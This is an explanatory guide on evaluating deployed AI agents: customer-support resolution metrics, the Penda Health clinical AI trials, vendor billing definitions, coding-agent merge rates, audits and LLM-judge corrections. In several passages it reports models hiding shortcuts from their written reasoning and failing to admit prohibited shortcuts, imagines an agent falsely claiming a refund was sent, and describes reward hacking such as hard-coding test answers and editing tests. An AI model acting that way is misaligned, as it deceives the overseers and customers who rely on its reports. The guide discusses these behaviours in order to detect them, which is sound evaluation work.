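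Suppose the support firm's records from last year show that an unsolved problem made a customer 6 percentage points more likely to leave within a year, and having to write more than once added 2 points. In a trial, the agent leaves 1% more customers with an unsolved problem than employees do, and 5% more customers have to write again. The predicted increase in customers leaving is

(0.01 × 6) + (0.05 × 2) = 0.16 percentage points.

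This is well within the firm's limit of 0.5 points, and the firm could have the estimate within weeks instead of waiting a year.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. The customers served by the agent and those served by employees must have been comparable to begin with, which random assignment ensures. Prentice's criterion must hold for the short-term measures taken together. Those measures must also predict leaving in the trial just as they did in last year's records. Suppose talking to a machine drives away another 0.4% of customers, whether or not their problem is solved. The true increase is then 0.56 points, which exceeds the limit, but the short-term results would not show it. Athey and colleagues point out that these two sets of data cannot be used to test Prentice's criterion, because the test requires the treatment, the short-term results and the long-term outcome for the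 same people.

They had such data from a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them using data from the other three. Using employment in only the first six quarters, they came close to the program's actual effect on average employment over nine years. Their estimate was also more precise than the direct one, with a 35% smaller standard error.

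That is encouraging, but early employment is a natural predictor of later employment, and the sites belonged to the same program. A support agent may differ from the employees it replaces much more than those sites differed from each other. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of short-term measures that have correctly predicted long-term effects in several studies. A company with several agents could start its own by keeping each agent's early results and adding the later ones when they arrive.

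### A medical AI tool with better records but no clear benefit to patients

Researchers have compared early and late measures of AI Consult, an AI tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The tool reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. After a red signal, the clinician must look at a warning before continuing. AI Consult only gives advice, so it is not a deployed agent, but measuring its success raises the same difficulties.

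*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. Every clinician in that group who answered a survey thought the tool improved care.

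The patients' own reports were less clear. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of visits, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

Better note-writing may also explain some of the improvement in the ratings. The physicians judged records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. If a clinician asked about a symptom but did not write down the answer, the physicians could conclude that the clinician had never asked.

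The researchers also had AI models rate the records. One of them, GPT-4.1, found 21.5% fewer treatment errors, compared with the 12.7% reduction physicians had found. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger effect, because a language model had also assessed the notes inside AI Consult. Clinicians may have revised their notes to suit the model's assessments. The AI ratings matched physicians' ratings more often than physicians' ratings matched each other, but this does not rule out a bias in favor of one group. A firm that uses an automated judge should therefore compare its ratings with human ratings separately for the agent's work and for employees' work.

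Another result should worry any organization that counts a problem as solved when the customer doesn't come back. Of the patients whom physicians considered to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicines. Patients probably judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed, so a measure based on how many sought care elsewhere would rate the worse prescribing higher.

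Managers at Penda had more success with another target, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal. They tracked it and showed clinicians how their own share compared with their colleagues'. The share fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. The physicians' ratings improved too, so clinicians were probably not just learning to satisfy the software. But the signal was more useful for diagnosis than for the choice of medical tests. Visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis had a diagnostic error rate of 46%, compared with 21% for a green one. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29% for red and 31% for green, so the signal did not help identify errors.

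A later trial at Penda made patients' health the main measure. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients and recorded how many experienced treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. A review of 2,000 visits again found better records among clinicians with the tool, whose odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate slightly favored the tool but was still compatible with no effect.

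The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so they do not show that AI Consult is useless. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, so good advice often had little chance to help. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15. This is a fairly good result for a clinic that wanted to lower costs without harming patients, but the benefit is still unproven for a clinic that wanted patients to recover more often. The University of Birmingham's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is accurate, but a reader could easily take better decisions to mean healthier patients.

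### Pair each measure with one that would expose gaming

No standard list of measures avoids these problems. In *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the AI company Writer, AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025) propose eleven measures, including an "Autonomy Index" for the share of steps an agent completes without human intervention. An agent that never asks for help would get a perfect score, even if it should have asked. They tried the measures only on simulated tasks whose results they generated themselves, so they could not show whether high scores benefit real organizations.

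A better approach is to ask how someone could raise each measure without helping anyone, and then add another measure that would get worse. The support firm might choose these pairs:

| Measure | How to raise it without helping | What would get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of counted resolutions | Make employees harder to reach | Phone calls from the same customers |
| Share of contacts the agent handles alone | Keep cases it can't solve | Customers who write again about the same problem |
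| Speed of replies | Answer before finding out what is wrong | Mistakes that employees have to correct |
| Customer ratings | Grant every refund request | Refund costs per contact |

Organization X, which padded its forecasts to meet its targets, would have looked much worse if it had also reported how far each forecast was from the result.

Pairing measures costs money because the firm has to connect records from different systems, such as phone calls and written contacts. If counted resolutions and phone calls both rise, managers also have to decide how many extra calls are acceptable. Combining the two into one score does not avoid this decision, because someone has to choose the weights, and people can learn to exploit those too. Pairs catch only the kinds of gaming that someone thought of, so the firm still has to read individual cases.

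### Keep some measures out of the agent's objective

A measure is more trustworthy if nobody uses it to train the agent, write its instructions or choose between versions. For example, AI developers often read the reasoning a model writes while it works, partly to see whether it is taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

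Suppose the two percentages are shares of all shortcuts, and the tasks stayed the same. For every 100 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it openly discussed about 89 and hid 11. Afterwards it would have discussed about 35 and hidden 20. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall by about 61%, but the total would have fallen by only about 45%, and the hidden ones would have nearly doubled. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

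The support firm could make a similar mistake with its agent's internal notes. If the notes sometimes include remarks such as "closing without confirmation", the firm can use them to find bad closures. But if it chooses the version of the agent with the fewest such remarks, it might get one that leaves them out without making fewer bad closures.

Withholding a measure from the team means giving up information that could improve the agent. If the team never learns which customers phone again, it cannot fix whatever made them phone. A withheld measure also becomes less useful as an independent check each time the firm rejects a version because of it, since the surviving versions are partly selected by it. The firm could let its internal auditor hold the results until the six-month decision and give the team general findings in the meantime. Employees should still know that the measure exists,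 since secret monitoring could damage their trust.

### Measure late outcomes on a sample and retest the link

Some of the most useful measures are too slow or expensive to collect for every contact, but the firm can collect them for a random sample. It could call 400 of each month's 10,000 customers 14 days after they first wrote and ask whether they still have the problem. At ten minutes per customer, this would take about 67 hours. If about 70% said the problem was solved, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. One month's calls could therefore reveal a large gap between the dashboard's figure and the actual rate, but they could not show whether the agent meets the firm's one-point limit.

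The firm also has to reach the customers it selects. Those who answer the first call may be more satisfied than the rest, or have more time. In the later Penda trial, researchers called patients daily if they could not reach them at first, and they lost track of only 90 of the 9,691. Calling repeatedly costs much more than sending a survey, but a small sample with few missing answers is often better than a large one with many.

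Even good follow-up may not be enough to detect changes in rare outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events such as hospitalization and death would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial. An organization in that position may have to rely on an early measure, but it should then describe the result as better records or faster replies, without claiming that the late outcome improved.

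The sample also lets the firm check whether its quick measure still works. It should check whenever the supplier replaces the model, the team rewrites the instructions or the refund policy changes. If counted resolutions rise by ten points after a change but the share of sampled customers whose problem was solved stays the same, the firm should stop using the count to choose versions until it knows why. Smaller gaps may take several months of calls to confirm.

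Retesting slows improvements because every important change has to wait at least 14 days for the calls, and longer for a precise answer. A team that changes its agent daily could combine the changes into a monthly release and test them together. It would then need fewer calls, but if the link broke, it would have to work out which change was responsible.

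## Decide when a task counts as done

The support firm's dashboard counts a contact as resolved once the agent has answered and the customer has stopped replying. A different rule would raise or lower the firm's 70% resolution rate even if the agent stayed the same.

### Four rules for a resolved contact

The loosest rule counts a task as done whenever the customer never reaches an employee. In customer service, this measure is called containment or deflection. A finance director may reasonably want it because it shows how much work the agent keeps away from staff. But it also counts customers who left before the agent told them anything useful. Suppose 1,000 of the firm's customers left this way and another 2,000 reached an employee. The containment rate would be 80%, ten points above the dashboard's figure.

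The firm counts a task as done when the customer goes silent after an answer. This rule excludes those 1,000 customers, but it still can't distinguish a satisfied customer from one who has given up, because both stop replying.

A stricter rule counts a contact as resolved only if the customer confirms that the problem is solved. This is better evidence about each contact, but many satisfied customers leave without confirming, so the measured resolution rate will probably be too low. Customers can also confirm too early, as when one thanks the agent for a refund that later fails.

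The firm can instead wait for a set period and count only the customers who don't come back with the same problem. This catches failures that customers discover later, as long as the firm can recognize a returning customer who uses a different email address or calls by phone.

### From 70% to 56%

The support firm decides to wait seven days. Of the 7,000 customers who fell silent, 1,400 write again about the same problem within that time. The firm attaches each return to the original contact, so the denominator stays at 10,000:

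(7,000 − 1,400) ÷ 10,000 = 5,600 ÷ 10,000 = 56%.

Even 56% is an upper bound on what the agent solved in a single conversation, because some of the 5,600 customers may have phoned, asked a friend or decided that a small refund wasn't worth the trouble. Others may write again on the eighth day or move to a competitor. Staying away also isn't a reliable sign of good service, since patients at Penda's clinics were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines.

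Some of the 1,400 people who came back will have had their problem solved on the second attempt, by the agent or an employee. The firm's written definition rightly includes them if the problem is gone after 14 days. But the dashboard had counted their first conversation as a success even though it did not solve the problem. To estimate how many of the other 5,600 problems the agent solved, the firm would have to check a sample.

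### What vendors charge for

Several vendors of support agents charge for each resolution, so their definition determines the customer's bill as well as the success rate.

| Vendor | When the buyer pays | If the customer silently gives up after an answer | If an employee takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | The customer confirms the answer or leaves without asking for more help | The buyer pays | Usually free if the customer asked for a person, charged if the buyer set up the handoff as part of a procedure |
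| Zendesk | The customer is silent for 72 hours and an AI model judges the request resolved | Depends on the AI model's judgment | Free |
| Salesforce | The conversation has at least two turns, no negative final feedback and no request for a person | The buyer pays | Free unless the customer's final feedback is positive |
| Sierra | The conversation meets criteria agreed in the contract | Depends on the contract | Usually free |

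Intercom, a software company now named Fin after its agent, charges the buyer $0.99 if the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". According to its help page, the buyer pays even when a customer leaves in frustration. The buyer can also pay when a customer asks for a person, the agent first requests more information, and the customer gives up. Intercom charges nothing if the customer ignores a clarifying question, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation. By that wording, the charge would stand if the customer phoned instead.

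Intercom itself misdescribed the rule at an event in May 2025, when it told buyers that they would not pay if an employee replied after the agent. It corrected this on its forum after a user, bosbeest (2025), complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The user was "pretty shocked" by the correction. Under the actual rule, the buyer may still pay for a resolution when an employee joins to finish the job, unless the customer had asked for more help.

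Zendesk introduced a stricter rule in May 2026. After 72 hours without a reply, an AI model reads the conversation to "confirm that the customer's request was satisfactorily resolved". Conversations that fail this check, or that an employee finishes, don't use up the buyer's paid allowance. This rule favors the buyer more than treating silence alone as success. But the model reads only the text, so it could approve a conversation in which the agent promised a refund that never arrived. Zendesk also earns more when the model approves more conversations, so buyers have reason to check its decisions.

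Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, charges $2. Its executive Prasad Raje gave Martin the formal definition in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. Among other conditions, the final feedback must be "not explicitly negative", and silence counts as resolution after two hours in a messaging channel or ten minutes on the phone. When asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". Salesforce promised when it announced the product that buyers would pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under the formal definition that is true only if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a person.

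This rule favors Salesforce when customers give up quietly. It favors the buyer when the agent does most of the work before an employee takes over, because Salesforce then usually gets nothing.

Sierra, which specializes in customer service agents, promises "clear, agreed-upon criteria for each outcome upfront" in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*. A buyer with good records and some bargaining power could insist on a waiting period before an outcome counts, but a buyer without them may end up accepting whatever Sierra proposes. The choice of outcome also matters because an agent can achieve a "saved cancellation", one of the results Sierra lists as chargeable, either by making a better offer or by making it tiresome to cancel.

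These differences make vendors' success rates hard to compare. Salesforce reports that its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, while Intercom reports an average of 67% across its customers. The three-point difference could easily come from different rules for counting a resolution, or from the kinds of questions people asked.

The consultant Bill Staikos, quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, says a harder question is who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or comes back later. Buyers still have good reasons to accept these contracts. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* reports that when Intercom launched its agent in 2023, buyers hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Paying per resolution shifts part of that risk to the vendor. It also makes the bill easier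 to predict from the number of conversations, and simple rules leave less to argue about. Salesforce offers buyers full transcripts if they dispute a charge.

A contract can be worth signing even if it counts some failures as successes. At the support firm, a fifth of the 7,000 contacts counted as resolved came back within a week. If the firm paid for all 7,000, each of the 5,600 that stayed closed would cost 25% more than the contract price. That may still be much cheaper than an employee's time. But the firm would also have to pay for handling the 1,400 that came back, and the contract price doesn't include the cost of the customers it lost.

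Another reason is that the people negotiating the definition of "done" benefit from a generous one. The vendor earns more, and the manager who chose the agent can report a higher success rate, but the customer who gave up has no say.

### What Klarna and Commonwealth Bank counted

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, but it may not have solved the customer's problem in all of them. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat inquiries, which is more relevant because it depends on what customers did afterwards. However, Klarna had only a month of data, so it could not have known about customers who came back later.

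When Klarna began recruiting people again in May 2025, it kept the assistant. Klarna says the assistant saves a lot of work but customers also need people. The early satisfaction scores may have been accurate for the simple questions the assistant handled in its first month. But they could not show how well it would serve customers with harder problems, or how customers would feel about having fewer people to talk to.

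Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone line. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank wanted to automate simple requests and free employees for more complex ones. The bank's measure was call volume, which it said had fallen by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

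The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the workplace relations tribunal. It told TechRadar, in *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. On August 21 the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. A spokesperson said in Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error* that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant.

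The bank admitted a mistake about staffing but didn't quite admit that the bot had failed. The bot could have taken 2,000 calls a week off employees while total calls rose by more than that for other reasons. But the union called the bank's claim "an outright lie".

Even if the bank was right about the 2,000 calls, they don't obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each call saved, and simple requests probably take much less than that. The bank may have had other reasons to consider the roles unnecessary, but a count of calls doesn't show how much work the calls involved. iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* describes the bot's job as sorting inbound calls. A caller it sends to the right department still needs someone to solve the problem.

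### When a code change is finished

Software teams have a similar choice. They can count an agent's work as done when it passes automated tests, when someone merges it into the main version of the code, when it has stayed there for some time, or when people use it.

METR measured the gap between passing the tests in SWE-bench Verified and being merged. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers came from three open-source projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so whether a change is merged evidently depends a good deal on who reviews it.

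METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The 68% baseline comes from so few changes that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be roughly 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it would remain even if the baseline were quite inaccurate. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

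The study has several limits. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the models, but the models could not respond to comments as human developers do. The maintainers also knew that their decisions were hypothetical, and the three projects supplied only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that projects often write tests for one particular solution, so other valid solutions may fail. In METR's small check of changes that had failed, this happened on only one of 27 tasks.

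The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and repeating the study on the same benchmark would not help much. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or solutions during training.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. For its FrontierCode benchmark, maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a single function to print every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines another way. The result looked identical on screen, but the change failed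 because the lines could end up in different places if someone later altered the function.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A change gets zero if it has any fault that would block a merge, and otherwise it earns between zero and full marks. Because changes without a blocking fault can earn less than full marks, the scores are not merge rates, and the share of changes without such a fault is at least as high as the score. Automated tests and AI models, rather than the maintainers themselves, apply the maintainers' criteria to each change.

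The same two models had scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version, and another model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition had also chosen larger and more varied tasks, so its stricter criteria explain only part of the drop. The scores suggest that the best current models still often miss maintainers' standards on difficult work. They don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed, because the two studies used different tasks and judging methods.

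In real projects, a merge can be weak evidence of quality. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the changes it examined, in which agents reorganized existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from a code-quality checker, though often while removing old ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, cites other research which found that most AI-generated changes receive no human review, and a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge was a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

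A change that nobody merges isn't always bad either. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) analyzed 8,106 fixes by five coding agents. Projects often left fixes unmerged because tests failed or the fix was incomplete, but also because of timing or how the team organized its work. For example, a good fix may arrive after someone else has solved the problem.

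Teams can get better evidence by checking later whether a merged code change is still in place and whether anyone had to repair it. But code may remain only because nobody has looked at it again. If the organization wanted a new feature, it also has to find out whether people use it, since merging more changes doesn't necessarily lead to even more software releases. For a bug fix, it is better to check whether the bug still affects the people who reported it.

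### A rule for finished work

An organization should count the problems people wanted solved, however many conversations or code changes each one takes. A customer who writes three times about one missing parcel has one problem, and a coding agent that splits one bug fix into five changes has fixed one bug.

The waiting period should be long enough for the affected person to notice a failure and respond. Someone who can't log in will notice at once, but a refund may take a week or more to reach a bank account, and a customer may not see a mistake in an invoice until the next one arrives. The support firm's 14 days allow for most refunds. The firm can use the seven-day figure to spot trouble early and the 14-day definition for its decision after six months. A much longer period would delay that decision and include customers who had come back with new problems, so the firm could follow up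 separately on the few kinds of request that need more time.

Handoffs to employees belong in a separate category. Counting them as failures gives the team a reason to make employees harder to reach, while counting them as the agent's successes would give a perfect score to an agent that hands off every contact. Under the firm's written definition, a problem that an employee solves still counts as solved, but the firm should exclude it from the count of problems the agent solved alone.

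The firm should keep abandoned contacts in the denominator and count them as unsolved unless it learns otherwise from the customer. It can exclude spam and its own test messages, because nobody needed help, but it should decide this in advance and report how many it removed.

The firm could ask its vendor to use the same rule and charge only when the customer doesn't return through any channel within 14 days. The vendor might refuse because it can't see the firm's phone records, or it might ask for a higher price. The firm can then accept the vendor's rule for billing and still use its own to decide whether to keep the agent.

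## Check a sample of the successes the agent claims

Under its seven-day rule, the support firm counts 5,600 contacts, or 56%, as resolved. Some of those customers may still have their problem. The firm can find out how many only by picking individual contacts and checking what happened afterwards.

### How organizations check agents now

Most organizations that run agents have people check the results, but few seem to do it in a way that produces a reliable success rate. Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in 2025. Only 31 of the respondents with agents in use answered the question about evaluation methods. Among them, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used an automated judge, 42% used fixed rules, and 39% used both human checks and an automated judge.

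Checking an agent's work isn't necessarily auditing it. At one company in the interviews, an agent suggests fixes for system problems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. This probably prevents many mistakes, but the engineers judge each suggestion before anyone knows whether it works.

Teams that used automated judges had a more useful arrangement, in which the judge gave each response a confidence score and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses plus a random share of the high-scoring ones. Without the random share, the experts would never see wrong responses that the judge had scored highly.

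Many teams also wait a long time to learn whether the agent was right. Programmers can run an agent's code immediately, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of an error only when it costs money or delays a patient's approval.

Even companies that build AI products don't always evaluate them well. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 of them. In 63%, people had little confidence that updating the model improved the product. About 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but a firm that only buys an agent may well have less expertise than these companies.

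*AlphaEval* also contains 94 test tasks taken from the work of seven companies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one agent product and 53 in another. Average scores also varied by field, from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. The scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The differences between them are still a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the software around the model changes, and to report results separately for each type of contact.

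### From 56% to 49%

To audit its agent, the support firm draws 400 of the month's 10,000 contacts at random. Fourteen days after each customer first wrote, the internal auditor's staff check what happened, such as whether the payment system sent the refund or the courier delivered the replacement. They also call the customer, because a refund can arrive without being what the customer wanted. They see how the dashboard classified a contact only after they have reached their own conclusion.

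A contact counts as a success for the agent if the problem is gone and the agent solved it in the first conversation, without an employee's help. The auditors separately record problems that employees solved.

Suppose 196 of the 400 contacts prove to be successes for the agent. That is 49%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. If the sample happens to have the same mix of contacts as the whole month, the result looks like this:

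| What the firm's system recorded | Contacts in the month | Contacts in the sample | Solved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved, and the customer did not write again | 5,600 | 224 | 196 |
| Resolved, but the customer wrote again within seven days | 1,400 | 56 | 0 |
| Not resolved | 3,000 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 196 |

Applied to the whole month, 49% is 4,900 contacts. Since 5,600 customers didn't return, an estimated 700 of them gave up silently. Together with the 1,400 who did return, that makes about 2,100 of the dashboard's 7,000 successes that weren't successes. The margin of 5 points is almost 500 contacts, so the number who gave up silently could be anywhere from 200 to 1,200.

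The firm draws its sample from all 10,000 contacts, including the 3,000 that its dashboard doesn't count as solved, because the agent might have solved some of those too. For example, a customer could get the right answer and close the window before the system registers it. The auditors found no such cases in this sample.

An agent's own report is not a reliable substitute for checking, though asking for one takes much less work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, questioned models after tests in which they sometimes took prohibited shortcuts. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The reason hardly matters for an audit, because an agent that mistakes a failed refund for a successful one will still report it as sent.

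Human reviewers are inconsistent too, as METR found with its maintainers. The firm can have two auditors check 50 of the contacts independently. If they often disagree, the definition of "solved" is probably too vague, and a larger sample won't fix that.

The auditors also need to determine the outcome of nearly every case. If they couldn't do so for another 20 of the 400 contacts, the agent's success rate in the sample could be anywhere from 49% to 54%. This uncertainty is in addition to the margin of error.

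### Check some groups more heavily than others

The firm can get a more precise answer from the same number of checks by dividing the contacts into groups before sampling, a method called stratified sampling. The firm already knows that the agent failed to solve the problem at the first attempt for the 1,400 customers who wrote again, so checking 56 of them teaches it little. Most of the uncertainty is about the 5,600 who stayed silent.

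Suppose the auditors check 300 of the silent customers and 50 from each of the other two groups. If they find the same success rates as before, the margin of error for the whole month falls from about 5 points to about 2. The samples of 50 still leave some doubt. If the auditors find no successes among 50 of the 3,000 uncounted contacts, the agent could still have solved as many as 6% of the 3,000, or about 175.

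Stratified sampling also helps with rare but expensive errors. If the agent closed 100 customers' accounts during the month, a random sample of 400 contacts would include only about four of them, so the firm should check all 100. When it calculates the overall success rate, it must weight these contacts at 1%, their share of the month's contacts. Otherwise a few bad closures would make the agent look much worse at its ordinary work than it is.

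### How an automated judge can confirm a wrong figure

The calls alone take about 67 hours a month, so the firm might prefer to have an automated judge read all 10,000 conversations. Suppose the judge passes 67% of them, although the agent solved only 49% of the problems. The judge's result would seem to confirm the dashboard's 70%, and its maker could still truthfully say that it recognizes 95% of successes.

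The judge overstates the success rate because it passes many unsolved problems. Its sensitivity, the share of solved problems that it passes, is 0.95. Its specificity, the share of unsolved problems that it fails, is only 0.60, so it passes 40% of the unsolved problems. It therefore passes 4,655 of the 4,900 solved problems and 2,040 of the 5,100 unsolved ones, for a total of 6,695, or 67% of the 10,000 problems.

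Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the judge's pass rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the support firm, this gives

(0.67 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.49.

A judge can also make an agent look worse than it is. With these error rates, the pass rate is too high when the true success rate is below about 89%, and too low above that. If the agent succeeded every time, the judge would still fail one contact in twenty.

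The firm can estimate sensitivity and specificity by running the judge on the 400 contacts that its auditors have checked. But these estimates are uncertain, and the formula magnifies the uncertainty because it divides by 0.55. The corrected rate has a margin of error of about 7 points by Lee and colleagues' method, compared with 5 for the audit alone, so the firm would be paying for a judge that made its answer less precise.

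A better judge could reverse this result. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven AI models judged which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For all seven, using the human ratings alone would have given a more precise estimate. On an easier set of tasks, even a fairly weak judge was accurate enough to improve on human ratings alone.

### When the agent changes, the judge's errors change too

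A correction is valid only as long as the error rates stay the same. Suppose the support firm updates its agent, and the new version writes more persuasively when it fails. It tells customers that it has "personally made sure" the refund is on its way when no refund exists. The judge now passes more failures, and its specificity falls to 0.40. If it still passes 67% of contacts, the true rate is

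(0.67 + 0.40 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.35 = 0.20.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved by the agent | 4,900 | 2,000 |
| Solved problems that the judge passes | 4,655 | 1,900 |
| Problems not solved by the agent | 5,100 | 8,000 |
| Unsolved problems that the judge passes | 2,040 | 4,800 |
| Total passed | 6,695 (67%) | 6,700 (67%) |

An update that bad would probably cause enough complaints for someone to notice. More likely, the agent would solve as many problems as before but make its failures sound more like successes. The true rate would then stay at 49% while the pass rate rose to 77%. If the firm corrected the pass rate with the old specificity, it would get 68% and wrongly announce a 19-point improvement.

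Judges' error rates differ between the systems they assess. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models on biology questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw ratings made it appear about 13 points less accurate. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased the error, making the better model appear 33 points less accurate. This is an extreme case, because the judge could hardly tell the better model's right answers from its wrong ones. But the raw ratings were misleading in all four of Fiedler's comparisons.

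The firm should therefore re-estimate the judge's error rates on contacts handled by the new version. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with any corrected result, and making a weaker claim if they are poor.

### Combining an audit with a judge

A technique called prediction-powered inference makes better use of a mediocre judge. The firm starts with the rate its auditors found, and then uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. In PPI++, the version that performed most consistently in Fiedler's tests, the estimate is

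audited rate + λ × (judge's pass rate for all contacts − judge's pass rate for the audited contacts).

The weight λ (lambda) is larger when the judge's ratings follow the auditors' more closely. Suppose the judge passes 67% of all contacts but only 65% of the 400 in the audit. The sample then probably contains slightly too many failures. The best λ here is about 0.6, so the audit's estimate of 49% rises to 49 + 0.6 × 2 = 50.2%. The margin of error falls from about 5 points to about 4. Without the judge, the firm would have to audit about 200 more contacts to get the same reduction. If the judge's ratings were unrelated to the auditors', λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to 49%.

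*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares these methods on real ratings of AI models by LLM judges. For some models, the confidence interval around the judge's raw rating never contained the true value in 1,000 random splits of the data. The intervals from the sensitivity and specificity formula did contain it, but were too wide to be of much use. The PPI++ intervals were about a third as wide.

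Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it remains correct when a firm reuses an old audit and the true success rate has since changed, as long as the judge's error rates are stable. Prediction-powered inference gives a biased answer in that case. The support firm can avoid this bias by auditing a fresh random sample each month. It can then use the judge's ratings to make the monthly estimate more precise and to notice sudden changes between audits, but the ratings shouldn't replace the audits.

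### When an agent satisfies the check without doing the job

Besides making ordinary mistakes, an agent can game a check, which researchers usually call reward hacking. It may report a task as complete when it isn't. It may pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. For example, a program meant to calculate delivery charges might just contain the expected answers to the five test questions. Or the agent may change the check itself, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes.

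Training is a likely cause. NIST, the American standards agency, explains that developers who train models by rewarding successful results must design the tasks carefully, because a model may otherwise learn an unintended solution that earns a high reward.

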